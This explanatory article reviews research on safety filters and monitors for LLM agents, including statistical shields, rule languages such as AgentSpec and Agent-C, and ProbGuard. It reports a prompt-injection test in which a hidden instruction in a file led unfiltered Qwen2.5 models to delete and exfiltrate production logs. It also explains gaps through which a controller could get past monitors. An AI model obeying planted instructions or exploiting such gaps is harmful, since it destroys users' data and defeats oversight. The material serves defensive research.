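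Suppose an action caused harm in 20 of 2,000 observations, and we want 95% confidence across ten state-action pairs with two possible outcomes each. Then β = √(0.001 · ln 400) ≈ 0.077, and the risk per step could be as high as 1% + β/2 ≈ 4.9%. Over ten steps, the worst-case risk is 1 − 0.951¹⁰ ≈ 39%, compared with 9.6% using the 1% estimate alone.

| Observations | Harmful outcomes | Radius | Worst case per step | Over ten steps |
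| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.077 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.077 | 3.9% | 33% |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 0.0077 | 1.4% | 13% |

The formula is very conservative for rare events. Even if none of the 2,000 observations ended in harm, its upper bound on the risk over ten steps is 33%. At the same confidence, an exact binomial calculation would give 0.26% per step and 2.6% over ten steps. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a related method that learns from a simulator, uses such exact intervals.

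An agent's log is not a random sample, because earlier results influence what the agent tries next. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number of observations, n, for each pair before looking at the logs, then use the first n and discard the rest. If a pair has fewer than n, they assume the worst of its possible outcomes.

To build the filter, a program first permits every action and computes the bound. If the bound is above the limit, the program forbids actions one at a time, starting with those whose removal reduces the risk most for the least loss of usefulness. It always finds a filter that meets the limit, since permitting only HALT reduces the risk to zero.

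### Tests on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the bound on a grid of 49 cells, where they knew the true probabilities. The controller had to cross the grid in at most 16 moves without entering a dangerous block in the middle, and 16% of moves slipped. With 12,000 logged runs and a limit of 10%, the filter had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. They repeated the test with 200 other datasets, and the true risk was always below the certified one. The filter forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs. With the discarded observations, it would have needed to forbid only 25.5%.

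They then simulated a file system in which an agent had to change a production file after obtaining confirmation. The facts were whether the agent was in the protected directory, had permission to write, had confirmation, and had already issued a destructive call. The agent could cause harm by giving itself production access before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that did neither.

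The table compares five filters built from these logs. The third column shows how often a controller that was trying to cause harm succeeded.

| Filter | Certified risk | Harm by a hostile controller | Forbidden pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baheri and Wei's | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Treats the estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Covers only the logged agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
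| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |

A competent agent completed 99% of tasks with each filter. The filter that treated the estimates as exact failed because it gave harm a probability of zero if the logs recorded no harm. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked the dangerous actions because it uses the worst case for untried actions.

Its certified risk of zero suggests that the permitted actions had practically no way to cause harm. If so, the filter worked much like an ordinary shield, and the file system hardly tested the statistical part of the method.

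### Seven controllers behind one filter

Baheri and Wei put the same filter in front of the scripted agent and three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model from 2024. They ran each size at two randomness settings, which with the scripted agent made seven controllers, and gave each controller 150 runs. In 39 of those runs, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. If the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, but the fourth refusal in a row ended the run. The table shows the results they list for five of the controllers.

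| Controller | Harmful runs without filter | With filter | Completed without filter | With filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, more random | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the 1,050 filtered runs ended in harm. At 95% confidence, each controller's rate of harm is at most 2%, and the average rate is at most 0.29%. Without the filter, the less random 7B model followed the hidden instruction and caused harm in 31 of its 39 attacked runs. In the filtered runs, the filter blocked 39 of this model's calls, all of them deletions specified by the hidden instruction.

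The filter did not reduce the number of tasks completed by any of the five models. The 3B model completed far more with the filter because it had been changing permissions before asking for confirmation, and after a refusal it went back and asked. Ending the run at the first refusal would have prevented this improvement. The filter may reduce completions in tasks where a forbidden call is sometimes the right one. The models also only had to name one of six tools, whereas most agents also choose file paths, recipients and message text.

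### What has to be true for the bound to hold

The facts have to include everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. Suppose the email example left out whether an email is waiting. States A and B would look the same, although opening the file is safe in A and not in B. The risk estimated from the logs would be an average over the two states, so a controller that opened the file only when an email was waiting could exceed the bound.

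Baheri and Wei tested this assumption by checking whether the outcome of an action also depended on the previous state. In the file system, they found no such dependence in any of the 15 pairs with enough data. When they removed the fact about confirmation, 4 of 7 pairs failed the test. They stress that the test can show that a fact is missing but not that the list is complete, because it checks only one step back and only actions that occur in the logs.

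The bound can allow for some dependence on history. If history can change the outcome probabilities by η, measured in the same way as β, the bound over T steps rises by at most Tη/2. The largest difference in the file system was 0.084, which could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it could add as much as 42 percentage points to a ten-step bound.

Engineers also have to list every possible outcome of each action. The file-system logs contained no harm, so the filter could account for harm only because someone had listed it as a possible outcome. If nobody knew that the mail server could send a waiting email later, state D would seem safe, and no number of harmless logs would correct the mistake. Listing too many outcomes is safe but loosens the bound. On the grid, allowing every action to lead to any cell would have roughly doubled the radius.

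The environment must respond the same way whichever agent acts. This assumption is reasonable for a file system if the action type records which directory a deletion affects. It is less reasonable when people or other agents respond. For example, someone may approve a request more readily if it is well written, so a more persuasive model could get confirmation more often than in the logs.

The bound also depends on the monitor reading the facts correctly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) compares rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can count how much money the assistant has sent to each recipient today, but checking whether an email contains personal information requires a fallible classifier. Repeated attempts raise the chance that an unsafe email gets past the classifier, as with any monitor whose errors are random.

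Ray also warns that logs from an unfiltered agent may not show how it will behave with a filter, because a refusal changes what it tries next, as with the 3B model. Baheri and Wei's bound avoids this problem because it holds for every sequence of permitted actions.

### Monitors that check rules without predicting risk

Many monitors for language-model agents check each call against written rules without calculating where it could lead. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or ask the language model to reconsider.

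With AgentSpec, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in the test, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. For an agent that writes code, Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90% of risky programs, but their table shows 333 of 422 flagged, or 79%. Excluding two categories in which the agent's code lacked the intended bug raises the share to 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs themselves and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. They also wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so these results do not show how well the rules handle unexpected risks.

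Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), checks rules about the order of calls, for example that a shop's agent must identify a customer before looking up an order. It records every call and its result. Before each new call, a solver checks whether the record would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If not, the language model has to generate a different call. In tests with open models, agents followed the rules 37.8% of the time without a monitor, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. *VIGIL* (2026) also uses a solver to check rules about whole runs.

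Checking one call at a time is enough if only the agent's own calls can break a rule and refusing a call is always safe. Then no state is like D, where a violation can follow no matter what the agent does. Ray proves that under these conditions a filter can enforce any safety rule it can track by refusing the next call that would break it. The filter cannot enforce a rule such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it would have to allow the payment before knowing whether the confirmation will come.

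If the environment can complete the harm by itself, as the mail server can, a person has to anticipate this and write a rule against the earlier step. A shield finds that step automatically if its model of the environment includes the server's behaviour. Neither AgentSpec nor Agent-C bounds the probability of harm that the rules do not mention.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) predicts risk from logs of the agent's past behaviour. The monitor learns how the agent tends to move between states and intervenes when the agent's estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. The estimate may not hold for a different language model. The experiments used 30 runs per task, although the paper's statistical guarantee requires at least 530 for the household tasks.

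Without the monitor, the household agent acted unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of tasks. Stopping it whenever the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but also reduced completed tasks to 10.4%. Warning the agent in its prompt instead of stopping it reduced unsafe runs to 14.1% and completed tasks to 47.7%. The warning does not block the unsafe action, so the agent can still take it.
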